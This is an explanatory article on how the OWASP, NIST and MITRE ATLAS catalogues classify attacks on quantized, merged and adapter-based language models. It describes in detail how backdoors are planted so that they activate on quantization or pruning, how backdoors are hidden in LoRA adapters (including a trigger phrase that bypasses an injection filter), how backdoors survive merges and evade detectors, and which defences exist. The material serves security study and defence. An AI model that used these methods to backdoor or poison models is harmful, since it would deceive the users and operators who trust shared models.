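# How the OWASP, NIST and MITRE ATLAS attack taxonomies cover quantized, merged and adapter-based models

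## What are quantization, merging and adapters, and what are the three catalogues for?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by doing arithmetic on a very large set of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer repeatedly feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained weights are saved in a file, which takes up about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, a common format. Many developers publish these files so that anyone can run the model or build on it.

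Ritch (2026) points out in *Spanner* that most open LLMs descend from other LLMs. Some users fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own examples to shift its weights towards a particular task. Others quantize it so that it fits on a cheaper machine, load a small add-on file called an adapter, or merge it with other fine-tuned models. An attacker can use any of these steps to slip harmful behaviour into a model that someone else trusts.

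Security teams look up such attacks in shared catalogues. Three are widely used: the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), the report AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE. They differ in what they count as an entry, so the same attack can appear under a different heading in each, or under none.

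### What the three operations do to the weights

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. If those values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. The file stores the whole number 3 for each weight, plus the shared step of 0.1, and the software multiplies the two when it runs the model. Four bits can represent 16 values, enough for the whole numbers from −7 to 7, so a step of 0.1 would cover weights between −0.7 and 0.7. Many schemes choose a separate step for each small block of weights, to fit the largest weight in the block.

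Rounding permanently loses information. A stored 0.3 could have been 0.26, 0.34 or any other value between 0.25 and 0.35. The result also depends on the step size. A step of 0.1 rounds both 0.26 and 0.34 to 0.3, but a step of 0.2 rounds them to 0.2 and 0.4, which are further apart than the original weights. Pruning, another way to compress a model, sets some of the weights to zero.

A quantized copy is therefore slightly different from the full-precision model, the version before quantization, which is usually the one the developer publishes and tests. Ritch's *Spanner* method measures the distance between two models from their weights alone, as an angle from 0 for equivalent models to about 1.57 for unrelated ones. In tests on models of one to two billion weights, an 8-bit copy was 0.020 from its original, a 4-bit copy 0.258 and a 3-bit copy 0.528. A hundred steps of fine-tuning moved a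 model by only 0.0176, so by this measure 4-bit rounding changes the weights far more than a short fine-tune does. But distance in weights is a poor guide to behaviour, because ordinary rounding scatters small errors across the whole model, while fine-tuning pushes the weights in a consistent direction.

An adapter leaves the base model's weights alone and adds to them. The commonest kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). One layer of a model multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes

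*h* = *Wx* + *BAx*

A *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. In a rank-8 adapter, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W*. The product of *B* and *A* is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the adapter can change every weight in *W* despite its small size, though only in the restricted set of patterns that rank 8 allows.

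Most real adapters are somewhat larger. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, took a census of 7,051 public LoRA adapters for seven popular base models on 24 November 2026. The median rank was 16, which doubles the figure above to 131,072 numbers per matrix, and 12% of the adapters had rank 8. Three quarters of all the adapters changed all seven main weight matrices in each block of the model. The median adapter file for an 8-billion-weight base model was 160 mebibytes, roughly one hundredth the size of the model.

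An operator can apply an adapter in two ways. The first is to load it separately from the base model. This adds a little computation for every word the model produces, but many adapters can share one copy of the base model, and popular serving software such as vLLM can load and unload them while it runs. The second is to add *BA* to *W* once and save the sum. The model then runs at its ordinary speed, but the adapter is no longer a separate file that somebody could inspect or remove. Engineers call this second option "merging the adapter", which is easy to confuse with the next operation.

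Model merging combines the weights of two or more fine-tuned models without further training. The usual recipe starts from the base model they share, works out how far each fine-tuned model has moved from it, and adds a weighted sum of those changes:

*W*(merged) = *W*(base) + λ₁ × (*W*₁ − *W*(base)) + λ₂ × (*W*₂ − *W*(base))

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.54 in a model tuned for mathematics and 0.47 in one tuned for French. The changes are +0.04 and −0.03. With both multipliers at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.505. The merge adds half of every change from both tuned models, including unwanted ones. Multipliers can also be greater than 1. One merge in Ritch's tests added 1.5 times a model's change to its base, which moved the weights further from the base than the tuned model's own weights were.

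### How common such files are

Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a study of how to verify a model's ancestry. The best count of altered models comes from *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which collected the records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026. It used uploaders' tags to link each model to its parent, which gave a family network of 685,139 models. The fullest download figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), for which trained annotators labelled the 200 most downloaded models of every week from June 2020 to August 2025. The table shows both sets of figures.

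| Kind of model | Models in the family network, February 2026 | Share of downloads, January to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 270,177 | 8.8% (all methods that train only a few weights, LoRA among them) |
| Quantized | 124,908 | 12.2% |
| Merged | 14,455 | 1.3% |

Adapters make up about 39% of the network, more than the 243,502 ordinary fine-tuned models. Quantized models are fewer but are downloaded more, and their share is rising fast, from 3.8% in 2024. Merges are rare by either measure. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found the same in an earlier snapshot of 1.86 million models. The merged share of downloads has fallen from 3.8% in 2023.

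These counts are rough because they depend on uploaders to tag their models honestly and thoroughly. The true numbers are probably higher, since more than 60% of the hub's models have no documented parent, according to a measurement cited in *modelDNA*. The "merged" label also covers more than the formula above. Wei and colleagues give an example of a merged model whose parents include both an image encoder and a language model, which is closer to connecting two models than to averaging them.

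Models are often quantized by someone other than their developer, so a user who downloads a 4-bit copy is often relying on the developer's reputation but running a file that someone else made. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who repackage other people's models, typically by quantizing them. Three such groups (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. In a sample of 66,909 established models, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found that quantized models made up 31.1% of the less-liked group but only 14.7% of the most-liked, while the two groups hardly differed by downloads. They suggest the likely reason is that users treat a quantized release as a convenient version of a model they already know. Laufer and colleagues found that a model's description page is on average about twice as long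 as that of a model derived from it.

### What each catalogue is for

OWASP is a non-profit community best known for its ranking of the ten worst security risks in web applications. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the risks to software built on language models. Each entry covers one risk to an application, with an explanation, example scenarios and countermeasures. The current edition dates from 3 August 2026. OWASP (2026) addresses it to developers, architects and security managers, and bases it on thousands of real incidents and the work of hundreds of experts. Prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions a model should follow, is still first. SC Media, a trade publication, lists supply chain risks and data and model poisoning among the other nine. LLM03 was Supply Chain in the 2025 edition, but excessive agency, the danger of giving a model too much power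 to act, is now third. OWASP numbers should therefore be cited with their year, as in LLM03:2025.

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, wrote its catalogue to standardize vocabulary. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), came out in March 2025 and is based on a literature review and conversations with specialists. It is voluntary guidance, meant to inform later standards and practice guides. Each entry is a class of attack with an identifier beginning with NISTAML. NIST classifies attacks by the type of AI system (predictive, such as an image classifier, or generative, such as an LLM), the stage of the system's life at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge of the system. Some classes appear under several goals. For example, data poisoning can break a system (a violation of availability)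 or make it give wrong answers (a violation of integrity).

Four of the five top headings in NIST's index describe what the attacker violates: availability, integrity, privacy, and the rules against misuse. The fifth, Supply Chain Attacks, describes the route an attack takes. An attacker who delivers a corrupted model this way still wants to violate something, so the fifth heading overlaps with the other four.

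ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) describes what attackers do at each stage of an operation. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks, and draws on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems with permission to test them. ATLAS is organised into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Case studies show the techniques in sequence. MITRE updates ATLAS continually, so counts soon go out of date. The security company Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0 of November 2025; by August 2026 another vendor page, Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, counted 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. Part of the growth came from a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed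 Defense, in which industry partners contributed new techniques, countermeasures and case studies (Cunningham, 2026).

| | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | NIST AI 100-2 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry is | a risk to an application | a class of attack | a tactic, or a technique that serves it |
| Entries stand in order of | importance | the attacker's goal, mostly | the attacker's progress |
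| Evidence | incidents and expert judgement | research literature and expert advice | observed attacks and red-team demonstrations |
| Current version | 2026 edition, August 2026 | 2025 edition, March 2025 | updated continually |

The evidence row probably matters most for quantized, merged and adapter-based models. An attack that exists only in research papers can easily get into NIST's literature review, but less easily into OWASP's list of ten, which draws on incidents. ATLAS falls between the two because a convincing demonstration is enough for inclusion.

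### Supply chain, poisoning and tampering

The three catalogues serve different purposes, so their categories are not competing alternatives, even though they all use some mix of the terms "supply chain", "poisoning" and "tampering".

"Supply chain" describes how the harm arrived, through a component that the victim obtained from someone else, such as a downloaded model. "Poisoning" describes what the attacker corrupted. Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data, while model poisoning, as NIST uses the term, corrupts the model and its parameters, which the attacker controls. "Tampering" describes how the attacker made the change, by editing a finished model's weights, structure or file directly rather than through its training data.

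The same attack can accurately be called poisoning, tampering and a supply chain risk. Suppose a stranger downloads a well-known model, edits some of its weights by hand, and uploads the result to a public hub under a trustworthy-looking name. This is poisoning because the model is corrupted, tampering because the weights were edited directly, and a supply chain risk because the victim gets the model from a public hub. In a real demonstration called PoisonGPT, a model's parameters were changed directly and the model was put on Hugging Face to spread false news. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* includes PoisonGPT as a scenario under the heading "Direct Tampering".

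An attack can also fit one of these labels without fitting the others. In another scenario from the same OWASP entry, developers installed a compromised version of a software library, a supply chain attack that touched neither a model nor its data. An employee who edits the weights on a company's own server tampers with a model without involving an outside supplier. An attacker who plants false documents where a company collects its training text poisons data without opening the model file.

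So two catalogues may file the same attack under different headings without disagreeing about anything. It is more informative to check whether the text under each heading describes what actually happens. All three words leave out when the harm appears. This matters for compression-activated attacks, in which the published model behaves well and becomes harmful only once the user quantizes or prunes it. NIST's classification does include a life-cycle stage, but it is the stage at which the attacker acts, which can be long before anyone could notice the attack.

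### Four levels of coverage

The comparison uses four levels of coverage because a yes or no would hide most of the differences between the catalogues. Each attack is assigned the highest level it reaches in each catalogue.

- **Has its own identifier.** The catalogue has a separate entry for the attack, with a number that other documents can cite.
- **Is named in the text.** The attack appears by name inside a broader entry or a discussion, without a number of its own. Malicious LoRA adapters are at this level in LLM03:2025, whose title mentions only the supply chain.
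- **Falls under a general definition.** Nobody wrote the attack down, but the wording of some entry is wide enough to include it.
- **Is not covered.** No entry describes the attack, even in general terms.

A reader can easily check the upper two levels by searching for a number or a word. Telling the lower two apart takes judgement, because a phrase such as "malicious model" can be stretched to cover nearly anything. An attack therefore counts as falling under a definition only if it meets the definition's conditions. For example, an edit to finished weights does not fall under an entry about corrupted training data, even if the damage is similar.

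## How can a model turn harmful only after it is compressed?

In a compression-activated attack, testing the full-precision model does not reveal the harmful behaviour, which appears only in the quantized copy. Ordinary rounding during quantization triggers this behaviour, so the attacker needs no access to the user's computer or quantization software.

### Why rounding can switch behaviour on

Quantizing with a step of 0.1 rounds every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 to 0.3. Two models whose weights differ only within such intervals therefore become identical when quantized. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that these models can behave differently at full precision, so testing one of them cannot establish how the quantized model will behave.

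Small shifts in a model's weights can add up to a change in its behavior. As a toy example, suppose a model refuses a dangerous request whenever the sum of 1,000 of its weights exceeds 320. If each weight is 0.34, the sum is 340 and the model refuses. Quantization changes each weight to 0.3, so the sum falls to 300 and the model complies. Each weight has moved by only 0.04, but all have moved in the same direction, whereas the scattered errors of ordinary rounding would largely cancel.

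An attacker can exploit the way quantization rounds a model's weights. They start with a model that misbehaves, then retrain its full-precision version to behave well while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the same quantized value. Quantizing the retrained model therefore produces the same weights as quantizing the original, and the harmful behavior returns.

An attacker can exploit pruning in a similar way, because models that differ only in the weights it removes become identical after pruning. The attacker can put harmful behaviour into weights that are likely to survive, and use weights that are likely to be removed to cancel it out. Pruning then removes the weights that suppressed the harmful behaviour.

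Most backdoors activate when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. In a compression-activated attack, compressing the model is the trigger, and the model may then misbehave on every request. Some of the newest attacks activate only when the model has been quantized and the input contains a phrase or concerns a topic that the attacker chose.

### From image classifiers to language models

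The idea is older than today's LLMs. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes a backdoor in image classifiers. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, it worked in 9% to 29% of attempts at full precision and in 96% to 100% at 4 bits. An ordinary backdoor, planted for comparison, worked at both precisions. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeats the experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, another image set, and reports success above 90% at 8 bits.

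The early attacks trained the benign and harmful versions together, which was unstable and often worked poorly. In 2023, Ma and colleagues split the training into two stages, still for image classifiers. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues applied that approach to LLMs. They attacked five models of one to seven billion weights and prepared each file to turn harmful when quantized to any of three common formats: the 8-bit LLM.int8() and the 4-bit NF4 and FP4.

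In the most worrying result, an attacked version of the model StarCoder-3b wrote secure code in 82.6% of tests at full precision but in only 2.8% after 8-bit quantization. The original model scored 70.5% at full precision, so a user who compared the two on security before quantization would have picked the attacked one. Other attacks made quantized models refuse harmless requests, up to 39.1% of the time, or insert the word "McDonald's" into their answers. Safety training did not help much. Phi-3-mini, which its developer had trained for safety, mentioned McDonald's in 0.27% of answers before 8-bit quantization and 72.3% after.

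An attacker can hide more when the rounding intervals are wider. Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1b, which makes its steps coarser and its intervals almost twice as wide. The gap in code security between the full-precision and quantized versions reached 80 percentage points for Phi-2 and 56 for StarCoder-1b.

### More complicated compression

In LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, the largest weight in a block sets the scale and each of the others rounds independently, so an attacker can calculate the exact interval in which each weight can change without altering its rounded value. Many people instead use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp and Ollama. Its most common quantization types, the k-quants, work by searching for the scale that gives the smallest error across a whole block. How one weight rounds then depends on the others in its block, so an attacker can't calculate these intervals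 exactly.

That turned out to be weak protection. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) used approximate intervals to attack nine k-quant types at once on three models. Their version of Llama 3.1-8B wrote secure code in 100% of tests at full precision and in 11% to 44% after quantization, depending on the type. In a separate test, four small chat models answered 0% to 15% of harmful requests before quantization with a 4-bit k-quant and 75% to 94% afterward.

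The same method worked less well on GPTQ, which uses sample text to decide how to round the weights. The share of secure code from a small Qwen model fell from 96.0% to 42.6%, but the McDonald's attack hardly worked, at 1.1%.

Later that year, *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks triggered by pruning on five models, using the three pruning methods available through vLLM. For the three models reported in most detail, the attacks succeeded at most 9.3% of the time before pruning, close to the rate for models that had not been attacked. After pruning, success ranged from 4.7% to 99.5%. The lowest rates came from SparseGPT, a method that adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. Quantizing the pruned models as well did not stop the attacks, and success rates stayed between 85% and 128% of their level after pruning alone.

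### The attacks of 2026

Recent work has made the attacks stronger and extended them to new kinds of model. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) uses a different training objective against the same three simple formats. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared this attack with the 2024 one. Averaged over the three formats, the new attack made the small model Gemma-2-2B refuse 100% of harmless requests, compared with 10.9% for the 2024 attack. However, a stronger attack can be easier to detect before the model is compressed. In one 8-bit case, which *ReQOR* left out of its comparison, the attacked model already answered 66.7% of harmful requests at full precision.

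Seo and colleagues also tested an attack by Zhan and colleagues that plants an oversized weight in a block, which enlarges the step size and can round the block's other weights to zero. For example, in a block whose largest weight is 0.7, the 4-bit step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3. If the attacker plants a weight of 14 there, the step grows to 2, and 0.26 becomes zero. In the eight set-ups where this attack worked, its average success rate rose from 0% at full precision to 68.2% after quantization.

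Dardini and colleagues studied translation models instead of chatbots. Their models translated mock military messages from English into Ukrainian and, once quantized, swapped words for friend and enemy. The full-precision versions made none of these swaps, but they had lost some general translation quality, which a strict test might have detected. The messages were synthetic and used a small vocabulary, which may have made the swaps easier to teach than with real messages.

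Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, attacked agents, which are LLMs that can operate other software, such as to book a flight or make a payment. The earlier method failed on agents because it damaged the model's ability to write valid commands, so the software rejected its output. Liu and Yan avoided this by changing only part of the model. They tested six models on three tasks. When the input contained the attacker's phrase, the attacks never worked at full precision, but they worked 76% to 100% of the time in the quantized format that suited each attack best. In a banking test, the agent followed an attacker's memo and copied private account values into an outgoing transaction every time when quantized, and in none of 100 trials at full precision.

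In all of these cases the attacker publishes a whole model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can publish just an adapter. Anyone can calculate in advance the errors that rounding will introduce into a well-known base model, and an attacker can train an adapter to respond to them. The combination is harmful even though the base model is genuine and the user quantizes it correctly. Li and colleagues built adapters for content moderation, financial sentiment and choosing software tools, and tested each with five 4-bit methods. The attacks worked on 48% to 100% of the targeted inputs after quantization and on at most 7.3% before. A benign moderation adapter made the same mistake on 7.3% of inputs, so a full-precision test would have shown nothing unusual.

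The table gives one result for each line of work on LLMs. Five of the rows use different tasks or models, so the table shows what is possible but does not rank the results.

| Attack | Model and compression | Harmful behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-2b, FP4 | mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 74.7% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 (GGUF) | Llama 3.1-8B, 4-bit k-quant | mentions McDonald's | 0.6% | 86.9% |
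| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 (pruning) | Llama 3.1-8B, half the weights removed by the Wanda method | mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, as measured by Seo and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, average of three formats | mentions McDonald's | 0% | 99.3% |
| Dardini and colleagues | M2M100-1.2B, NF4 | swaps friend and enemy | 0% | 85.0% |
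| Liu and Yan | Qwen3.5-9B, NF4 | recommends a chosen travel company | 0% | 100% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B with an adapter, NF4 | marks unsafe content as safe | 7.3% | 70.7% |

Researchers built all of these models for their own tests. Liu and Yan say they do not claim any public model carries such an attack.

### Adding noise and repairing the model

The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them. The noise moves some weights out of their rounding intervals, so quantization no longer produces the model that the attacker prepared. In the 2024 tests by Egashira and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of Phi-2's code that was secure after 8-bit quantization from 18.5% to 97.5%, with no loss on a standard coding test. A tenth of that noise raised the share only to 32.6%, while ten times as much ruined the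 model's coding ability.

The right amount also varies between models. In the GGUF tests, Egashira and colleagues found that 0.001 suited Qwen2.5-3B, but Llama 3.1-8B began to lose quality at that level and needed only 0.0001. They found these levels by trying several and checking whether the attack stopped, which a user cannot do without knowing what the attack is or whether there is one.

Noise also fails against planted oversized weights. In tests by Seo and colleagues, it cut the attack's success rate only from 68.2% to 58.7%, probably because a small change to a weight makes little difference when the quantization steps are very coarse. Two purpose-built defences did no better. QVec, which counteracts the overall shift that quantization causes, left the success rate at 65.6%, and QuantGuard, which changes how individual weights round, left it at 69.4%.

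Seo and colleagues' own method, ReQOR, cut the share of attacks that worked to 0.3%. It runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantized model and compares each layer's output with what the full-precision weights would produce from the same input. It then corrects the differences with an add-on in the same form as a LoRA adapter. The full correction increased the average model size from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes, which gives up much of the saving from quantization. A smaller version increased it to only 2.90 gibibytes but left 6.9% of the attacks working.

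This is the best result so far, but the method treats the full-precision model as the standard of good behaviour, so someone who has only the quantized file cannot use it. Seo and colleagues tested it on models of at most seven billion weights, and did not test it against an attacker who knows about it and keeps the differences small on harmless prompts.

Defences against the pruning attack are less consistent. When SparseGPT used examples of refusals to select which weights to remove, a Qwen model's rate of harmful answers fell from 86.7% to 3.7%, and its scores on general benchmarks fell by about three points. With Wanda, another pruning method, the same step only lowered the rate of harmful answers from 93.0% to 90.3%. Fine-tuning the pruned model on refusals brought the rate close to zero within five training steps, but only because Egashira and colleagues knew which behaviour to remove.

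### Testing the file that will run

The more obvious remedy is to test the compressed model itself, as Egashira and colleagues recommended in 2024 to both users and hubs such as Hugging Face. A few minutes of testing would expose a model that mentions McDonald's in most of its answers.

Testing the quantized model would not reliably expose an attack that also needs a trigger phrase. Liu and Yan's quantized agents never called the attacker's tool without the phrase, so they would have passed ordinary tests. Inspecting the weights did not help either, because the statistics Liu and Yan checked matched those of a clean model to three or four significant figures. They conclude that the best check is to run the same model at full precision and in each quantized format, compare its behaviour, and also search for hidden triggers.

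Li and colleagues turn the comparison into a procedure for testing adapters. The tester prepares questions with known answers and groups them by topic, such as drugs or weapons. They run the adapter on each question with the full-precision base and again with the quantized base, then count the answers that were right before and wrong after. The adapter fails if the count in any group exceeds a preset limit. Counting by group matters because an overall average can hide an attack on one narrow topic. The test can still miss such an attack if the tester didn't include that topic, and it must be repeated whenever the quantization settings change.

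An attack may also fail if the user chooses a format that the attacker did not plan for. Dardini and colleagues prepared a translation model for 8-bit quantization, where it swapped 84% of the friend-or-enemy terms. It swapped 46% in NF4 and only 5% in FP4, both 4-bit formats. Liu and Yan's attack failed completely on GPTQ but still worked 87% of the time on AWQ, another popular method. Changing format is not a reliable defence, though, because the attack in *Mind the Gap* covers nine quantization types with one file.

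### Who compresses the model, and when the harm appears

To classify one of these attacks, a reader needs to know what the attacker published, who compressed the model, whether that person was honest, and when the harm first appeared. The last row of the table below describes a different kind of attack, included because it can look the same to the victim.

| Case | What the attacker publishes | Who compresses | Honest? | Where the harm first appears |
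|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization by the user | a full-precision model | the user | yes | on the user's machine |
| GGUF | a full-precision model | usually a third party, who uploads the result | yes | in the third party's file |
| Pruning | an unpruned model | the user | yes | on the user's machine |
| Disguised adapter | an adapter | the user, who quantizes a trusted base model | yes | when the adapter runs on the quantized base |
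| Dishonest quantizer | a quantized file | the attacker | no | in the attacker's file |

In the first four cases, the attacker finishes their work before a normal test would find anything harmful. The attacker trains their own copy of the model or adapter on harmful examples, and nobody corrupts a developer's training data. The person who compresses the model follows the usual steps.

Many GGUF users never see the full-precision model. In this attack, they download a file that is already harmful because a volunteer quantized the model without knowing that this would activate the harmful behavior. The attack is still compression-activated, but the volunteer, rather than the user, compresses the model.

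Someone dishonest alters a harmless model while compressing it and uploads the result. This is ordinary model tampering, because the original would be safe at any precision and the harm comes from the alteration. The victim again finds, however, that the developer's version behaves well and the quantized copy does not.

Repeating a quantization and checking whether the files match can distinguish a dishonest quantizer from an honest one. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. All of them omitted the software environment, which matters because different compiler settings can produce slightly different files. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details for four repositories of Qwen models, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. A digital signature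 is no substitute for this test, because a dishonest quantizer can sign a tampered file.

Repeating the quantization and getting an identical file does not show that the original model is safe. If the full-precision file is malicious, someone who quantizes it honestly will produce a harmful file, and anyone who repeats the work will get the same one.

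## How can an adapter or a merge bring in harmful behaviour?

Loading an adapter, merging models and fine-tuning can each make a model harmful, as compression can. The attacks take four forms. A single adapter can carry a backdoor. A merged model can inherit a backdoor from one of the models it combines. Adapters that are harmless individually can cause harm when combined. A model can also behave well until its user fine-tunes it.

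### A backdoor in a single adapter

To put a backdoor in an adapter, an attacker trains it on ordinary examples of the adapter's advertised task, plus a few that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, tried this with a coding adapter and a maths adapter for Llama-2-7B. They trained one version of each to mention Amazon when a user asked about OpenAI, with backdoor examples making up only 1% to 2% of the training data. The backdoored coding adapter mentioned Amazon in 85% of its answers about OpenAI and the backdoored maths adapter in 92.5%, while the clean adapters never did.

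The maths adapter with the backdoor scored 29.9% on a standard maths test, close to the clean adapter's 30.2% and above the 27.7% that Llama-2-7B scored alone, so users would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

The trigger can also be a phrase that only the attacker is likely to type. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) built an adapter that screens incoming text for prompt injection, using the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to the 546 genuine ones in the training set. The resulting adapter let through every malicious test prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Its accuracy on ordinary text was 95.7%, the same as without the poisoned examples. If a company installed this adapter as a security filter, the attacker could use the phrase to bypass it.

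The attack's success depends heavily on the number of poisoned examples. With ten, it almost never worked on the small model, but with five it worked 58% of the time on the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen. Success also depends on the adapter's rank. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32, with no real difference in ordinary accuracy. The median public adapter has rank 16, so most have a high enough rank for a backdoor like this one.

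*LoRATK*, the later published version of the work by Liu and colleagues, describes a backdoor adapter that an attacker trains once and then merges into many useful adapters made by other people. The merged adapters keep both their useful skill and the backdoor. This complicates classification, because two adapters that behave identically can have been made in different ways. Lelle describes the security-filter attack as training data poisoning, although the attacker owned the data. The last step in *LoRATK* is arithmetic on finished weights, which is closer to tampering.

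Good performance does not show that an adapter is safe. *JailbreakLoRA* (Wei et al., 2026) describes an adapter that answers harmful requests when a trigger is present, and reports that it also improved performance on ordinary tasks by an average of 16.5%.

### Looking for a backdoored adapter

One of the two kinds of detector Lelle tested runs the adapter on many inputs with different phrases in front and looks for phrases that change the answer unusually often. On 34 adapters, it separated clean adapters from backdoored ones perfectly when the phrases included something close to the trigger. Without such a phrase, it caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms.

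It is hard to guess what will count as close, though. The Qwen adapter reacted to any mention of an RFC (96% success rate) but much less to references to other standards in the same format (17%). An adapter for Llama 3.2 1B, trained with the same trigger, reacted to almost anything that began with the word "per". When Lelle used a trigger that imitated an administrator's override, one of the detector's two measurements stopped working.

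The other detector measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are spread across its matrices, without running the model. It also worked perfectly on the small Qwen model, scoring 1.00, but scored 0.65 on the 7-billion-weight version. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A cut-off chosen for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's settings file and adjust for it, but would need a collection of known clean and backdoored adapters for each base model.

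Attackers can also try to evade detectors of this kind. *Causal Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues) describes an attack that blends a clean adapter with a poisoned one, keeping the clean weights where the advertised task depends on them most. PEFTGuard, a detector trained on thousands of adapters, caught none of the blended adapters.

Removing part of the adapter can weaken the attack. When Liu and colleagues deleted their maths adapter's changes to the model's feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, this cut the share of answers mentioning Amazon from 92.5% to 35% without lowering the maths score. Lelle traced the security-filter backdoor mainly to the same layers. But the attack still worked in 35% of answers, and many adapters need their feed-forward changes to do their intended job.

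### A backdoor that survives a merge

When the merging multiplier is 0.3, a common choice, a backdoor's changes to the weights shrink to 30% of their original size in the merged model. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that this reduction defeated existing backdoors in image classifiers. Attacks that worked well on a single model succeeded less than 20% of the time after a merge.

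The paper's own attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker supplies only one of the models and has no control over the merge. The attacker therefore trains the backdoor to work whether the multiplier is small or large, without needing to know which one the victim will use.

The backdoor can even affect tasks that the merged model gets from other people's models. In one example, the attacker offers a model that recognises everyday objects, and the victim merges it with somebody else's model for traffic signs. The merged model then classifies a speed limit sign as a stop sign if the image contains the attacker's trigger.

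Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to LLMs in *Merge Hijacking*, testing it on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B. In their main test, they merged three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B: one that recognised paraphrases, one that judged whether a passage answered a question, and one that spotted hate speech. Only the paraphrase model was malicious. It had learned to answer "merging" whenever the input contained the rare word "MG".

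An ordinary backdoor, planted for comparison, worked every time before the merge and never afterwards. The new backdoor worked every time on all three tasks when Yuan and colleagues merged the models by simple weighted addition, and 92% to 97% of the time with three more complex methods.

The malicious paraphrase model scored 80.8% on its own task, the same as a clean one, so testing it on that task before the merge would not have exposed it. The merged model scored 74.4% on paraphrases, compared with 77.8% for a merge of clean models, and was within a point of the clean merge on the other two tasks.

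An attacker can easily make a backdoor strong enough to survive a merge if they don't mind damaging the model. An earlier method, LoBAM, which amplifies the backdoor's share of the malicious model's changes, also reached 100%, but the merged model's accuracy on hate speech fell from 85.8% to 60.8%. Yuan and colleagues also amplify the backdoor, but they first drop some of its changes at random, with smaller changes more likely to be dropped. They then train the model on its advertised task so that it stays useful. Their tests used short classification tasks and a one-word output, so they are weaker evidence of whether a merge would preserve a more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

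Yuan and colleagues tried three defences: rewording the input to break up the trigger, CLEANGEN, which intervenes while the model generates text, and fine-pruning, which removes some of the model's neurons and retrains the rest. None of them stopped the attack. Zhang and colleagues had no more success with existing defences for image classifiers. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) proposes changing the merging method, for a user who has only the finished models and doesn't know which of them, if any, has a backdoor. It also deals with image classifiers.

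### Adapters that are harmful only together

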